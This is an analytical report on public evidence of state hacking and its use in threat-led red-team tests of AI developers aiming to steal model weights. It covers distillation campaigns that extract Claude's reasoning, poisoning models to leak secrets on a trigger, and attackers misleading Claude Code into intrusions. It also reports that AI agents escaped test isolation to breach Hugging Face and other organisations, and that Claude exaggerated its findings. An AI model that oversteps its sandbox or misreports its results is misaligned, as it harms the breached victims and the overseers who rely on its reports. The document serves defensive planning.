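A few sources show state operators from the inside, even when no victim has detected them. In August 2016, an unidentified party calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to publish hacking tools that belonged to the Equation Group. Kaspersky had described this group the year before, and most experts believe it is part of the US National Security Agency (NSA). The newest files in the first release dated from 2013, but some still worked, and Cisco confirmed that one exploited a previously unknown flaw in its firewalls. In May 2017, a month after the Shadow Brokers released a set of tools for attacking Windows, the WannaCry ransomware used one of them to spread around the world.

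The leak fills the fields for skills and tools better than any vendor's report could, because it contains the attacker's own tools. It also included slides that appeared to describe an operation against a company that connects Middle Eastern banks to the SWIFT payment network, though the company denied that anyone had broken in. Those slides are about as close as the public record comes to a top-tier state scenario for a bank. The files show much less about how the operators chose their targets, how long they waited and what they did when something went wrong.

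The files also offer rare evidence of how incomplete the public record is. Researchers at CrySyS Lab, a Hungarian university group, analysed scripts that checked whether other attackers were already on a victim's computer. The scripts looked for traces of about 45 state operations, some of which the researchers could not identify. The NSA therefore seems to have been tracking attackers missing from public catalogues.

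The files of i-Soon, a Chinese contractor, show a very different sort of operation. In February 2024, somebody posted more than 500 of its documents online, including contracts, product brochures and employees' chat messages. The chats ran from 2018 to January 2023, about a year before the leak. They show who the customers were (mainly China's police, intelligence and military bodies), what they wanted, and how much employees complained about their pay. In March 2025, American prosecutors charged eight i-Soon employees and two police officers. They said the company's price was between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email account it broke into.

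The i-Soon files are excellent evidence about motive, customers, organisation and resources, but weaker evidence about methods, since a brochure describes what a product is supposed to do. They mostly describe routine work. A company that sells access to mailboxes one at a time looks more like a supplier of many ordinary operations, at OC4 or below, than part of an OC5 operation. A provider who used i-Soon as a model for China's best hackers would portray them as underpaid and disorganised.

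### Indictments and government advisories

Prosecutors can draw on evidence that security companies never see. In July 2018, the US Department of Justice charged 12 Russian military intelligence officers over the hacking of the Democratic Party in 2016. The indictment names the officers and their units, and lists which of them sent deceptive emails, developed malware or searched the stolen files, often with exact dates. It appeared about two years after the hacking, which is quick for a document with this much detail.

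Indictments are most useful for identifying the operators, their organisation and the dates of incidents, which technical reports often omit. They give less detail about methods, because prosecutors need to prove that a crime took place, not explain how to reproduce it. Allegations against Russian officers are also untested in court, because Russia does not hand them over for trial. Governments tend to bring charges after an operation has already become a scandal, so indictments add detail to known operations more often than they reveal unknown ones.

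Government advisories are more useful for methods. In February 2024, American agencies and their allies published a joint advisory on Volt Typhoon. The group had broken into communications, energy, transport and water organisations and kept access to some for at least five years. The oldest activity was already that old at publication, though much of the rest was recent.

The agencies set out the group's methods stage by stage, with references to ATT&CK. They also judged that the group wanted to be able to disrupt critical infrastructure in a crisis or conflict, arguing that its choice of victims didn't fit ordinary espionage. The ECB's invented APTxx has almost exactly the same motive, and this makes Aldmoor's scenario 2, in which the group keeps hidden access to the payment hub, look much less speculative. But the motive is an inference, and the agencies may have had secret evidence for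 it that a provider can't check.

Advisories fill more fields of an attacker profile than any other public source, but governments write them to help defenders find the attacker, so they concentrate on behaviour that leaves traces and on groups still active enough to be worth hunting. Readers can't tell from the Volt Typhoon advisory whether other groups are doing the same thing more quietly, or what proportion of the group's victims the agencies had found.

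### Investigations of single operations

The most detailed public account of an apparently top-tier operation began with luck and an unusual victim, the security company Kaspersky. Kaspersky noticed odd traffic from iPhones on its office Wi-Fi and found that somebody had infected its employees' phones. It announced the attack, which it called Operation Triangulation, in June 2023. The earliest traces dated from 2019, so the operation had run for about four years.

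Kaspersky's researchers did not describe the full chain of flaws until December 2023. The attackers sent an invisible message that infected the phone without any action by its owner, and used four zero-days to take control. One involved a hardware feature of Apple's chips that Apple's software did not appear to use, and the researchers couldn't explain how the attackers had learned about it. The spyware stayed only in memory, so restarting the phone removed it, but the attackers could then infect the phone again.

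The case fills in the fields for skills and methods in great detail but leaves those for identity and motive almost empty. Russia's security service blamed the United States and accused Apple of helping, which Apple denied, while Kaspersky did not name a state. A company with fewer specialists, or one that watched its office Wi-Fi less closely, would probably have missed the operation. Even after publication, a provider who relied on the general press could overlook it. Silobreaker's *Nation state actors and sophisticated campaigns examining potential biases in reporting* found that security publications covered such topics widely, but mainstream media in the Five Eyes countries (the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) covered them less.

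The other deep investigation was an official one into a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558. In the summer of 2023, the group read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including senior American officials. It had obtained one of Microsoft's signing keys, a secret that Microsoft's systems use to prove that a login is genuine, which let it forge logins to other people's mailboxes. The US State Department discovered the intrusion in June, thanks to an alert its own staff had written and to detailed logs that many customers did not have because Microsoft charged extra for them.

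The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of American officials and industry experts, published its review in April 2024, less than ten months after the discovery. The board assessed that the group was affiliated with the Chinese state and linked it to the 2009 attacks on Google and the 2011 attack on the security company RSA. The review gives a good account of the victims, the dates, the forged logins and Microsoft's mistakes, such as leaving a key from 2016 in service. The US government dismissed the board's members in January 2025, so the same panel cannot write a follow-up.

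Although Microsoft's engineers cooperated fully, the board could not establish how or when the group had obtained the key. Microsoft had investigated 46 hypotheses. In September 2023 it said that the key had probably ended up by accident in a file recording a software crash, and that the intruders had taken it through an engineer's account. In March 2024 it said it had found no such file containing the key. A provider writing a scenario from the review could copy the forged logins and the reading of the mailboxes almost exactly, but would have to invent how the key was stolen, which is the part most like copying a model's weights.

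## The public record of state attacks on AI developers

As of December 2026, no government, security company or AI developer has publicly confirmed that a state stole the weights of a frontier model. The public cases involving AI developers concern an internal forum, employees' mailboxes, chip designs, and the answers that models give customers. Some of the suspects may well work for a state, but nobody has publicly proved it.

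This record excludes two well-known intrusions into Microsoft, which develops AI models and has long supplied OpenAI with computing power. Storm-0558 was after government mailboxes. Midnight Blizzard, a Russian group, read senior executives' email and reached some of the source code, as Microsoft disclosed in early 2024, but Microsoft said the group had started by looking for what the company knew about the group itself. States can evidently break into companies that build AI, but nothing public suggests that either group was after the AI. The record also excludes insider disputes that involve no foreign government, such as the AI company xAI's 2025 lawsuit against a former engineer whom it accused of taking secrets on his way to a job at OpenAI.

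### Break-ins and deceptive emails

Early in 2023, an intruder got into an online forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their work. *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024), which relies on The New York Times and its unnamed sources, reports that the intruder copied details of how the company designed its AI but did not reach the systems where it builds and stores its models. Executives told the staff and the board in April 2023. They did not tell the public, because no customer or partner information had been stolen, or the police, because they saw no link to a foreign government. The story came out in July 2024.

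The executives' reasons for ruling out a state are not public. They also did not call the FBI, which was best placed to check because it could have compared the intruder's servers and tools with classified files on foreign intelligence services. Fortune (2024) connects the breach with Leopold Aschenbrenner, an OpenAI employee who warned the board that the company was doing too little to stop China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. His warning shows that one well-informed insider thought a state could get in, but it isn't evidence that one had.

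The 2024 case is much better documented. In May that year the email security company Proofpoint saw a group it calls UNK_SweetSpecter send malicious emails to fewer than ten people, who all seemed directly connected to one leading American AI organisation. OpenAI confirmed in *SweetSpecter* (2024) that some of its employees were among the targets. The sender posed as a ChatGPT user who needed help and attached a file called "some problems.zip". Anyone who opened the shortcut inside would have seen a list of error messages while the computer quietly installed SugarGh0st, a program that lets an attacker run commands, take screenshots and copy files.

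OpenAI said its filters had kept the emails out of corporate inboxes. But the group had also emailed employees' personal accounts, which company filters do not normally protect. OpenAI learned of the campaign from an outside source whose security team had seen the emails, so its filters had blocked the emails to corporate accounts without alerting the company to who was behind them.

The evidence linking SweetSpecter to a state is weak. SugarGh0st is a customised version of an old tool that Chinese-speaking attackers often use, and earlier campaigns contained traces of the Chinese language. Proofpoint had no other evidence for the attribution and could not tie the group to a particular state objective with high confidence. It thought the group probably wanted unpublished information about generative AI, and noted that Reuters had reported on 8 May that Washington was planning to limit Chinese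 access to the technology. Proofpoint first observed most of the malicious files that day, so the Reuters report is unlikely to have prompted the attack, though the wider policy might have.

A provider could use this case almost as it stands, because it includes a disguise that suits an AI developer, a named tool, the servers behind it and a choice of targets. The provider would not have to adapt the procedure from an attack on a bank. The group also used ChatGPT, so OpenAI could read some of its preparations, including a request for attachment names that would not be blocked. But Proofpoint did not consider the malware or the attack chain technically sophisticated. A few competent professionals could have run the campaign, which puts it at about OC2 or OC3 on RAND's scale.

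A similar group, TA419, turned to AI policy in 2026. *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026) reports that in February the group posed as a senior Anthropic employee and asked an analyst at an American think tank to comment on the military use of Claude, Anthropic's model. From July it posed as two former US officials and invited experts to join an invented policy panel or help with a Senate report on export controls. Later messages carried malware or tried to trick people into handing over their passwords. Proofpoint linked the group to China through its malware, servers and choice of targets, and concluded that it was interested in how the US makes AI policy, not in stealing technology. Fewer than ten people received the emails. RBC-Ukraine's *Шпигуни під маскою Anthropic* adds that Proofpoint found no confirmed break-in but warned that the campaign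 might be larger than it looked.

TA419, a suspected state group, impersonated an Anthropic employee to contact a policy analyst. The case is only marginally relevant to this record because TA419 attacked neither Anthropic nor its employees, but it shows that the group knew which Anthropic employee an analyst would answer. A red team could do the reverse and write to the developer's staff in the name of a policy expert the staff know.

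Suppliers are harder to cover because chip companies supply many industries besides AI. In July 2025, Proofpoint described three Chinese state-sponsored groups that had sent phishing emails to Taiwanese chip makers, their suppliers and the investment analysts who follow them. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) reports that the company banned ChatGPT accounts whose activity overlapped with that of one of these groups. AI developers depend on those chips, but nothing public suggests that the groups were trying to reach a developer through its suppliers. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* lists criminal cases about AI hardware, such as the detention of an Nvidia employee in Taiwan. These cases concern smuggling and illegal exports. They are evidence that China wants the hardware, but they contain nothing that a red team could imitate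 on a developer's network.

### The engineer who copied Google's files

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Prosecutors said he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023, and downloaded them to his own computer in December 2023, shortly before he left. The files covered Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that coordinates thousands of chips to train large models, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026), and these accounts do not mention model weights.

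The 2024 indictment includes two details that would help a red team. Prosecutors alleged that Ding pasted text from Google's files into the notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them, which helped him avoid immediate detection. They also alleged that a colleague used Ding's badge to enter a Google building while Ding was in China, so that Ding appeared to be at work.

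In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Justice Department officials said the theft was for the benefit of the People's Republic of China (*Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*). In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions. He found no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, and concluded that Ding had, at most, come to want "to make money off the Chinese government" (quoted in MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). The theft convictions stand, and on 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to a year in prison less a day (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026).

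Of the cases, Ding's has the best evidence about method and the clearest ruling against a state link. But a threat intelligence provider doesn't need proof beyond reasonable doubt, as a criminal court does. Ding had founded a company in China, applied for a government-sponsored talent programme and, according to prosecutors, planned to adapt Google's computing platform to China's needs. A provider could reasonably cite him as an insider whose private ambitions might end up serving a state, but should not cite him as a state agent.

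Ding's pace also matters for a scenario. According to The Next Web, Google detected and reported the copying, but 19 months passed between the first upload and the download to his computer. A red team with 12 weeks would have to copy faster, and an insider who copies everything in an afternoon is much easier to notice than one who copies a few files a week. Theft of a frontier model's weights would also be harder to hide, because they take up far more space than 500 documents and would be hard to disguise as someone's notes.

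### Copying a model by asking it questions

Developers often train a small model on the answers of a larger one, a legitimate technique called distillation. A rival that can query the larger model enough times can do the same without permission. This gives the rival some of what it would have gained by stealing the weights.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) contains the most detailed accusations. Anthropic said it had disrupted campaigns by seven China-based laboratories since February. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to the technology company Alibaba, with a peak of nearly three million a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts, or up to about 860 per account. Each request carried a fixed instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering, and Anthropic said Alibaba then used the transcripts to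 train its Qwen models. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to another.

Another laboratory sent more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different trick for extracting Claude's reasoning, then used the few that worked in a larger campaign. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), Anthropic also accused the Chinese developers Moonshot and DeepSeek of routing their own customers' conversations through Claude and training on its replies.

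Two days before Anthropic published, the NSA, the FBI and CISA issued a joint advisory on the same practice. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and said the companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls the advisory the US government's most detailed public account so far.

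The evidence that these companies did the copying looks fairly strong, since developers can trace accounts, payments and traffic. But outsiders can't inspect the developers' records, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. The agencies' agreement isn't independent confirmation either. Anthropic shares intelligence with the authorities, and the White House has promised to share its own with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so both accounts may rest partly on the same data. The accounts do differ on Xiaomi, which Anthropic accuses but which is not among the six companies the agencies accuse.

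The link to the Chinese state is weaker. The agencies said only that the government was probably aware of what the companies were doing. A government can know about a practice without ordering it, and a company trying to catch up with its rivals has enough reason to act on its own. These companies are therefore suspected proxies at most.

A threat-led test aimed at the weights would gain little from copying this method, because the attackers came in as customers and didn't need to break in. The case is more useful for judging motive. Chinese laboratories have gone to great trouble to obtain the capabilities of American models, but Anthropic had seen no attempts against its Mythos models, which aren't available to the general public. To copy one, an attacker would first have to get inside Anthropic or one of its trusted customers.

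### The cases side by side

| Case | Suspected actor | Strength of the attribution | Method | What the actor wanted | Who reported it, and their interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's staff forum, 2023 | Unknown | None; executives saw no link to a foreign government | Not public | Details of OpenAI's AI designs | The New York Times, from unnamed sources; OpenAI had kept quiet |
| Google's AI infrastructure, 2022–23 | Linwei Ding, an employee with ties to Chinese companies | Prosecutors proved the theft; the judge rejected the state link | Uploads to a personal account | Designs and software for training large models | Justice Department, which wanted a conviction; Google, the victim |
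| OpenAI's staff, 2024 | SweetSpecter | Fair for Chinese-speaking operators, weak for a state | Emails carrying malware | Probably unpublished information about generative AI | Proofpoint, which sells email security; OpenAI, whose filters had worked |
| Taiwan's chip industry, 2025 | Three Chinese groups | A security company's assessment that a state sponsors them | Deceptive emails | Probably information about chips and the chip market | A seller of email security |
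| AI policy experts, 2026 | TA419 | A security company's assessment, from malware, servers and targets | Impersonation, malware and password theft | Insight into American AI policy | The same seller of email security |
| American models, 2024–26 | DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and others | Fairly strong for the companies; the state was "likely" aware | Mass querying, often through fake accounts | The models' abilities, especially reasoning | Anthropic, a competitor; US agencies, in a technology contest with China |

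A complete list would be longer, particularly for suppliers, because the news rarely reports attacks on them as attacks on AI. Five of these six cases have a named suspect, but in three of them the name is a security company's label for unidentified people. No intelligence service is named in any of the six. The method is described for five cases, but only the 2024 emails are documented in enough technical detail to reproduce the attack step by step. None of the cases involves model weights.

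The forum case is the only one in which an outsider got into an AI developer's internal systems, and the only one without a suspect. The record therefore contains no example of a state operator moving through an AI developer's network towards something valuable, which is the part a scenario about a top-tier state actor needs most. A provider would have to base that part on attacks on other kinds of company.

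### Official warnings without cases

Governments were warning about states stealing AI before there were public cases to cite. In October 2021, the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center listed AI among the five technologies it most wanted to protect from foreign theft. Two years later, the heads of the Five Eyes countries' security services jointly accused China of stealing technology on an unprecedented scale, and AI was among the fields they discussed. In April 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, circulated a memo about the copying of AI by foreign actors, mainly in China. According to ASIS International, he described "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" and coordinated campaigns.

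These warnings help fill in one field of an adversary profile, the motive. On the 5x5x5 scale, such a warning might earn B4, because nobody outside the agencies can judge the evidence behind it. The timing of a warning also matters. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) notes that the memo came a month before President Trump's planned trip to Beijing, where he expected to seek economic concessions. The trip gave the White House a reason to publish the accusation then and to word it strongly, though that doesn't make the accusation false.

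### What the 2026 agent incidents add

Some evidence about AI companies' defences comes from incidents that involved no state. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for much of the industry. METR, an evaluation organisation that investigated the attack, found that about 700 agents had taken part, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April.

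The incidents revealed two weaknesses that an outside attacker could also use. The barriers around test environments failed, and a gap that lets an agent out could let a thief send data out. A company that stores models for thousands of others was also vulnerable, so a state might do better to start with a shared supplier than with the developer.

OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack of 11 to 13 July. A week is quick for an investigation, but the company was examining its own systems, and the agents had made no serious effort to hide from outsiders. These details don't help a provider describe an adversary, but they belong in the Targeting Report, where they would support choosing a supplier or a test environment as an entry point.

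### Few attacks or few discoveries

The public record may be short because states have seldom attacked AI developers, or because they have attacked them often but few of the attacks were detected or made public.

States may have made few attacks on AI developers because other ways of catching up cost less and carry less diplomatic risk than a top-priority intrusion. A state can let its companies query American models, hire experienced engineers and study published research. A stolen model also becomes outdated quickly, and until recently few governments may have thought a language model worth an OC5 operation. The known attempts were small and fairly crude, which would be odd if the same state already had hidden access, although different services in one country often don't share their access.

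News of breaches also leaks. Somebody told The New York Times about the OpenAI forum breach, though the company had decided to stay silent. In December 2026, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026), American officials told the same newspaper that hackers tied to China were suspected of breaching several government agencies, including sensitive networks that the CIA and FBI use. If spy agencies can't keep breaches quiet, an AI developer whose staff often change jobs would struggle to hide the theft of its best model for years. This argument applies only to thefts the developer has discovered.

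Thefts of model weights may rarely be discovered, because copying weights leaves the original in place and customers notice nothing wrong. Careful operators can also stay hidden for years, as those behind Operation Triangulation did. AI developers are young companies that have grown very fast, and their logs may not go back to the period that matters. OpenAI needed an outside tip to learn who was writing to its staff. A developer that finds an intruder may choose not to disclose the breach if no customer data was taken, as OpenAI did in 2023.

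The lack of public reports of top-priority operations against AI developers is weaker evidence that none happened if such operations are likely to stay hidden. Suppose there have been either none or exactly five, with equal probability. If each operation had a 50% chance of becoming public by now, all five would stay hidden about 3% of the time (0.5⁵), and the lack of reports would raise the probability of none from 50% to 97%. If each had only a 10% chance, all five would stay hidden 59% of the time (0.9⁵), and the probability of none would rise only to 63%. These numbers are invented, and the operations might not be independent, since one discovery often leads to others. But for attackers who design their operations to stay hidden, 10% seems closer to the truth than 50%.

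Which reading is more plausible therefore depends on the attacker. There have almost certainly been many more ordinary state intrusions, such as those using malicious emails or stolen passwords, than the public record contains, because one security company with a partial view found several. The absence of a public case of a top-tier state actor stealing weights should hardly change anyone's estimate of whether it has happened. A provider that treats this absence as a sign of safety makes the same mistake as one that records "no activity" for an intelligence service it has not observed.

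### Evidence that would separate the two readings

The most direct evidence of how often states attack AI developers would come from independent investigators searching for old intrusions at several developers, checking who had read the weight files and where large amounts of data had gone. If they found nothing in complete records covering several years, that would support the view that attacks are rare. A clean result from incomplete records would prove little, so the investigators would need to publish how far back the logs went and which machines they covered. A developer's own statement that it has "no evidence" of theft also proves little if its records are incomplete.

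Developers could also confidentially report every serious intrusion to a public authority, which would publish only the totals. Outsiders don't know whether OpenAI's 2023 decision not to disclose an intrusion was unusual. If the authority counted 40 intrusions in a year when the press reported two, the public record would be a poor guide to how often intrusions happen.

Some evidence might come from the attackers' side. A leak like the i-Soon files could include a list of the customers' targets, which would show whether AI developers were among them. Prosecutors or defectors might describe an operation years later. If reports in 2027 or 2028 revealed intrusions that began in 2023 or 2024, that would suggest the current lack of public cases is due to the time it takes for intrusions to become public.

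A theft might also be discovered when the stolen model is used, but mass querying has made a model's behaviour harder to interpret as evidence. A foreign model that answers like Claude may have been trained on Claude's answers, so similar behaviour no longer points to stolen weights. Investigators would need to compare the weights themselves, and a state running the stolen model in secret would not let them.

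Threat-led tests could also help estimate the chance of discovering a state attack, because they measure how often a developer notices an intruder. If a red team reached the weights at several developers and the defenders missed most of its steps, the chance of discovering a real state operation would be low, and the lack of publicly reported attacks would be weak evidence that none had happened. If the defenders caught nearly every step, the test would give only an upper limit on the chance of discovery, because a top-tier state would probably be harder to catch.

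## Expert judgement and scenarios for attacks not yet seen

No public case shows a state moving through an AI developer's network towards its model weights, so a provider who wants that scenario has to forecast it. TIBER-EU makes room in the test for such a forecast, called scenario X, but gives little guidance on which unseen attacks are plausible. AI developers can turn to RAND, which asked experts how someone might steal model weights and how likely each method was to work.

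### What scenario X allows

The ECB gives two reasons for including a scenario X. The firm's defences may be good enough to stop conventional methods, so a real attacker would try something new. A scenario may also be very important to the firm even though no intelligence supports it. The European Commission allows the threat to be "potentially fictive", provided it has predictive value for the firm. The ECB also wants the scenario customised to the firm, so a provider shouldn't offer every client the same futuristic attack.

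The threat intelligence provider leaves part of scenario X open so that the red team can settle the details during the attack. If nobody planned a scenario X, the control team, the red team and the test manager can agree to turn an existing scenario into one during the attack. The ECB doesn't require the provider's agreement. The testers could therefore design their own attack without an analyst asking whether any real adversary would attempt it. Separating the provider from the red team is supposed to prevent this. A control team could avoid the problem by inviting the provider to the discussion.

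A test has at least three scenarios and only one may be a scenario X, so at least two must rest on threat intelligence. A firm that runs five scenarios may still include only one scenario X. The limit probably exists because testers could use a forecast that nobody can check to justify almost any attack they wanted.

The cap most restricts an organisation whose worst threat is also its least documented. Suppose an AI developer uses scenario X to imitate a top-tier state using a method not yet seen. Its other scenarios might imitate an extortion gang and a group like SweetSpecter, whose emails to OpenAI's staff are well documented, though the developer may worry about both much less. The developer could still spend most of the 12 weeks on scenario X, since the ECB doesn't say how to divide them between scenarios. A developer that adopted the method voluntarily could run two or three forecast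 scenarios, but it could not then claim to have followed TIBER-EU.

### How RAND chose its attack vectors

RAND uses "attack vector" to mean a method that brings a thief closer to the weights, such as cracking a password or bribing an employee. The researchers collected these methods by reading the literature and interviewing 32 people. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. The others were six government information security specialists, six prominent people from the security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers, and two insider threat specialists.

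The researchers looked for a successful real-world use of each attack vector that the literature or the experts suggested. They kept a vector if they found one, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts testified that it had happened, though the evidence was not public. This left 38 vectors in nine categories.

The experts then rated how likely a single operation at each OC level would be to succeed with each vector, from 1 (up to a 20% chance) to 5 (over 80%). The table shows how many vectors got the top score for the two state levels in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*.

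| Category | Example | Vectors | Score of 5 at OC4 | Score of 5 at OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Exploiting a zero-day | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Compromising credentials | Tricking an employee into revealing a password | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Undermining access controls | Planting a backdoor in a login product | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Bypassing the main defences | Finding a less secure copy of the data | 3 | 1 | 1 |
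| AI-specific attacks | Tampering with machine-learning software | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Unusual access to data or networks | Wiretapping | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Physical access | Getting past a building's entry controls | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| Supply chain | Compromising a supplier's equipment | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Human intelligence | Getting an agent hired | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| **Total** | | **38** | **9** | **20** |

The human intelligence row has the largest difference between OC4 and OC5. Six vectors gain two points between these levels: reaching a network with no outside connection, evading physical entry controls, breaking in with weapons, getting an agent hired, exploiting leverage over an organisation, and using access that the organisation has approved. None of these is an ordinary network attack, so a red team that stays on the network will leave out much of what, in the experts' view, separates a top-priority operation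 from a routine one. TIBER-EU lets testers enter buildings if the firm consents and the law allows it.

### How much precedent there is

RAND says attackers have already used the "vast majority" of the attack vectors it lists, though the cases come mostly from other industries. Intruders reached the retailer Target through the company that maintained its heating and ventilation, and entered the password manager LastPass through an employee's home computer. Similar attacks could work against an AI developer, which also has suppliers and employees with home computers, but these cases don't show how an intruder would find the model weights once inside.

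The precedents get weaker towards the top of the scale. For attacks with individual zero-days, RAND cites Operation Triangulation and Stuxnet, the malware that used at least four zero-days to sabotage Iran's nuclear programme. For access to zero-days "at scale", its examples mostly concern how states could build up a stock, such as China's requirement that researchers tell the government about the flaws they find and the official US process for deciding which flaws to keep secret. None of these examples describes an intruder using dozens of zero-days against one victim. Yet RAND thinks the number matters a great deal, because monitoring software and a few layers of defence may stop an attacker with two zero-days but fail against one with 50.

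RAND relies on testimony to fill this gap. Many of its national security experts said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public. Outsiders can't check this, and people who work in national security may be inclined to see threats. But the experts are among the few who could know, and the leaked NSA scripts that searched for other states' operations are consistent with their claim. A provider could grade such testimony B4 on the 5x5x5 scale. That grade is enough to justify including a method in a scenario, but not to describe how anyone carried it out.

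### What the scores can support

RAND's experts scored attacks on an imagined average technology company with only basic security, and counted an attack as a success if it helped the thief get closer to the weights, so the scores don't measure a developer's chance of losing its weights. That chance may be lower, because a frontier developer should be harder to attack and a theft may need several vectors in sequence. But each score covers a single operation, and repeated attempts raise the chance of success. If a vector has a 10% chance of working each time, and the attempts are independent, ten attempts give a 65% chance that at least one succeeds (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A low score is therefore a poor reason to drop a method from a scenario about a state that can keep trying.

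The scores are also less precise than they look. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND describes the results as a rough centre of opinion rather than a true average. It also discarded any judgement that known cases contradicted. That rule mostly removes judgements that are too low, because a recorded attack can prove that a method is feasible, but the lack of one can hardly prove that it isn't. Scores for rare methods could therefore be too high. RAND worries more about underestimating states, since its list can't include methods that none of the experts knew about.

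The experts agreed most about the weaker attackers and least about the strongest, OC4 and OC5. They differed widely over side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from a machine's power use or radio emissions, and over zero-days at scale. They largely agreed that insiders were a major risk. They also agreed that nobody could be confident about the AI-specific attacks.

One of those AI-specific scores can be compared with later events. In 2024, the experts gave both OC3 and OC4 operations a 20–40% chance of succeeding through distillation. By 2026, Anthropic and American agencies were accusing several Chinese companies of distilling models on a huge scale. The comparison is loose, because companies such as Alibaba have far more resources than a criminal gang, and copying some of a model's abilities is not the same as getting its weights. Still, RAND's warning that the nature of distillation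 attacks could change very quickly has held up better than the score.

### RAND's follow-up and the top level

In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the method to algorithmic insights, the know-how behind AI models. Twenty experts took part in their May 2025 workshop, half of them remotely. The resulting list has 44 attack vectors, including six new ones, such as drawing secrets out of employees in conversation and reading their screens over their shoulders. The participants considered human intelligence the greatest threat.

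A provider shouldn't put the new scores in the same table as those from the 2024 study, because the two scales seem to measure different things. In the new study, experts answered yes or no on whether each attack was feasible, and the researchers converted the combined answers to a five-point scale. A 5 therefore seems to mean that nearly everyone answered yes, whereas a 5 in the 2024 study means that an attack has more than an 80% chance of working. An attack could score 5 in the new study even if every expert thought it was unlikely to succeed.

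The study also describes two risks that would suit a scenario X. A coding assistant with access to a developer's whole codebase might reveal secrets to an employee who isn't cleared to see them. An attacker might also poison a model's training data so that the model collects secrets and leaks them when triggered. Security staff at frontier developers told the researchers they were increasingly concerned about both. Neither risk requires a named attacker, and a provider could tailor both to the tools a particular developer uses.

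RAND also defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, which set out what it would take to stop attackers at the OC level with the same number. It says that an SL4 system "can likely thwart" most OC4 operations, but only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most OC5 operations. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that protecting insights at the fourth level would already require disconnected networks, shielded rooms, limits on foreign travel and independent checks on hardware. They expect these measures to reshape how a developer works, and think some may need government help.

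### Which attackers developers say they can stop

AI developers have been fairly open that they do not aim to stop the most capable states. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stronger protections, called ASL-3 after the third level of its safety scale, that were meant to stop criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, most insiders, and state programmes that used broad, untargeted techniques. Anthropic excluded states that targeted the company specifically, using new chains of attack or recruited insiders. It has since rewritten its policy, so the 2025 wording may not describe its current aims.

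The 2025 revision of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework used RAND's security levels. It recommended SL2 to SL4 depending on what a model could do, with SL4 for models that could automate AI research, and did not recommend SL5 for any model.

These statements affect what a developer can learn from a test. If a company says it can't stop a top-tier state, a red team that plays one and reaches the weights has confirmed what the company already believed. The test could still show how long the theft took and whether anyone noticed, and both could be worse than the company expected. But a scenario about an ordinary criminal group or an untargeted state campaign would be a better check on the company's claims, because a successful attack would contradict them.

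### How AI tools change the forecast

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group had used Claude Code, its programming assistant, to attack about 30 organisations. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and a few of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The group had told Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a security company. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

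The report has weaknesses as evidence. Anthropic did not publish the technical traces others would need to check the attribution, and a company that sells AI may benefit from a story about how capable its model is. But Anthropic also reported that Claude had exaggerated its findings and claimed to have passwords that didn't work, which a purely promotional account would probably have left out. The group relied mainly on ordinary open-source tools, and the model sent requests at a pace no human could match. This looks like a fast, noisy campaign rather than the patient work expected of an OC5 operation.

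If people do only 10–20% of the work and AI does the rest, a team of ten can do as much as 50 to 100 people could without AI. A group with OC3's headcount could then do roughly as much work as one with OC4's, but it would still lack OC4's legal cover, intercepted communications and recruited insiders. With the same help, three red-team testers working for 12 weeks could do the equivalent of up to 360 person-weeks of work, which is only about 7% of the 5,200 person-weeks at the upper edge of OC4.

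AI will probably change the lower levels most. RAND's experts already gave an OC5 operation the top score for finding and using individual zero-days, so better tools can't raise that score. They gave the same method a 2 at OC2 and a 4 at OC3, so those scores can still rise. If criminals start using methods that once suggested a state attacker, a provider will find it harder to tell attackers apart by technique and will have to rely more on motive, patience and choice of target.

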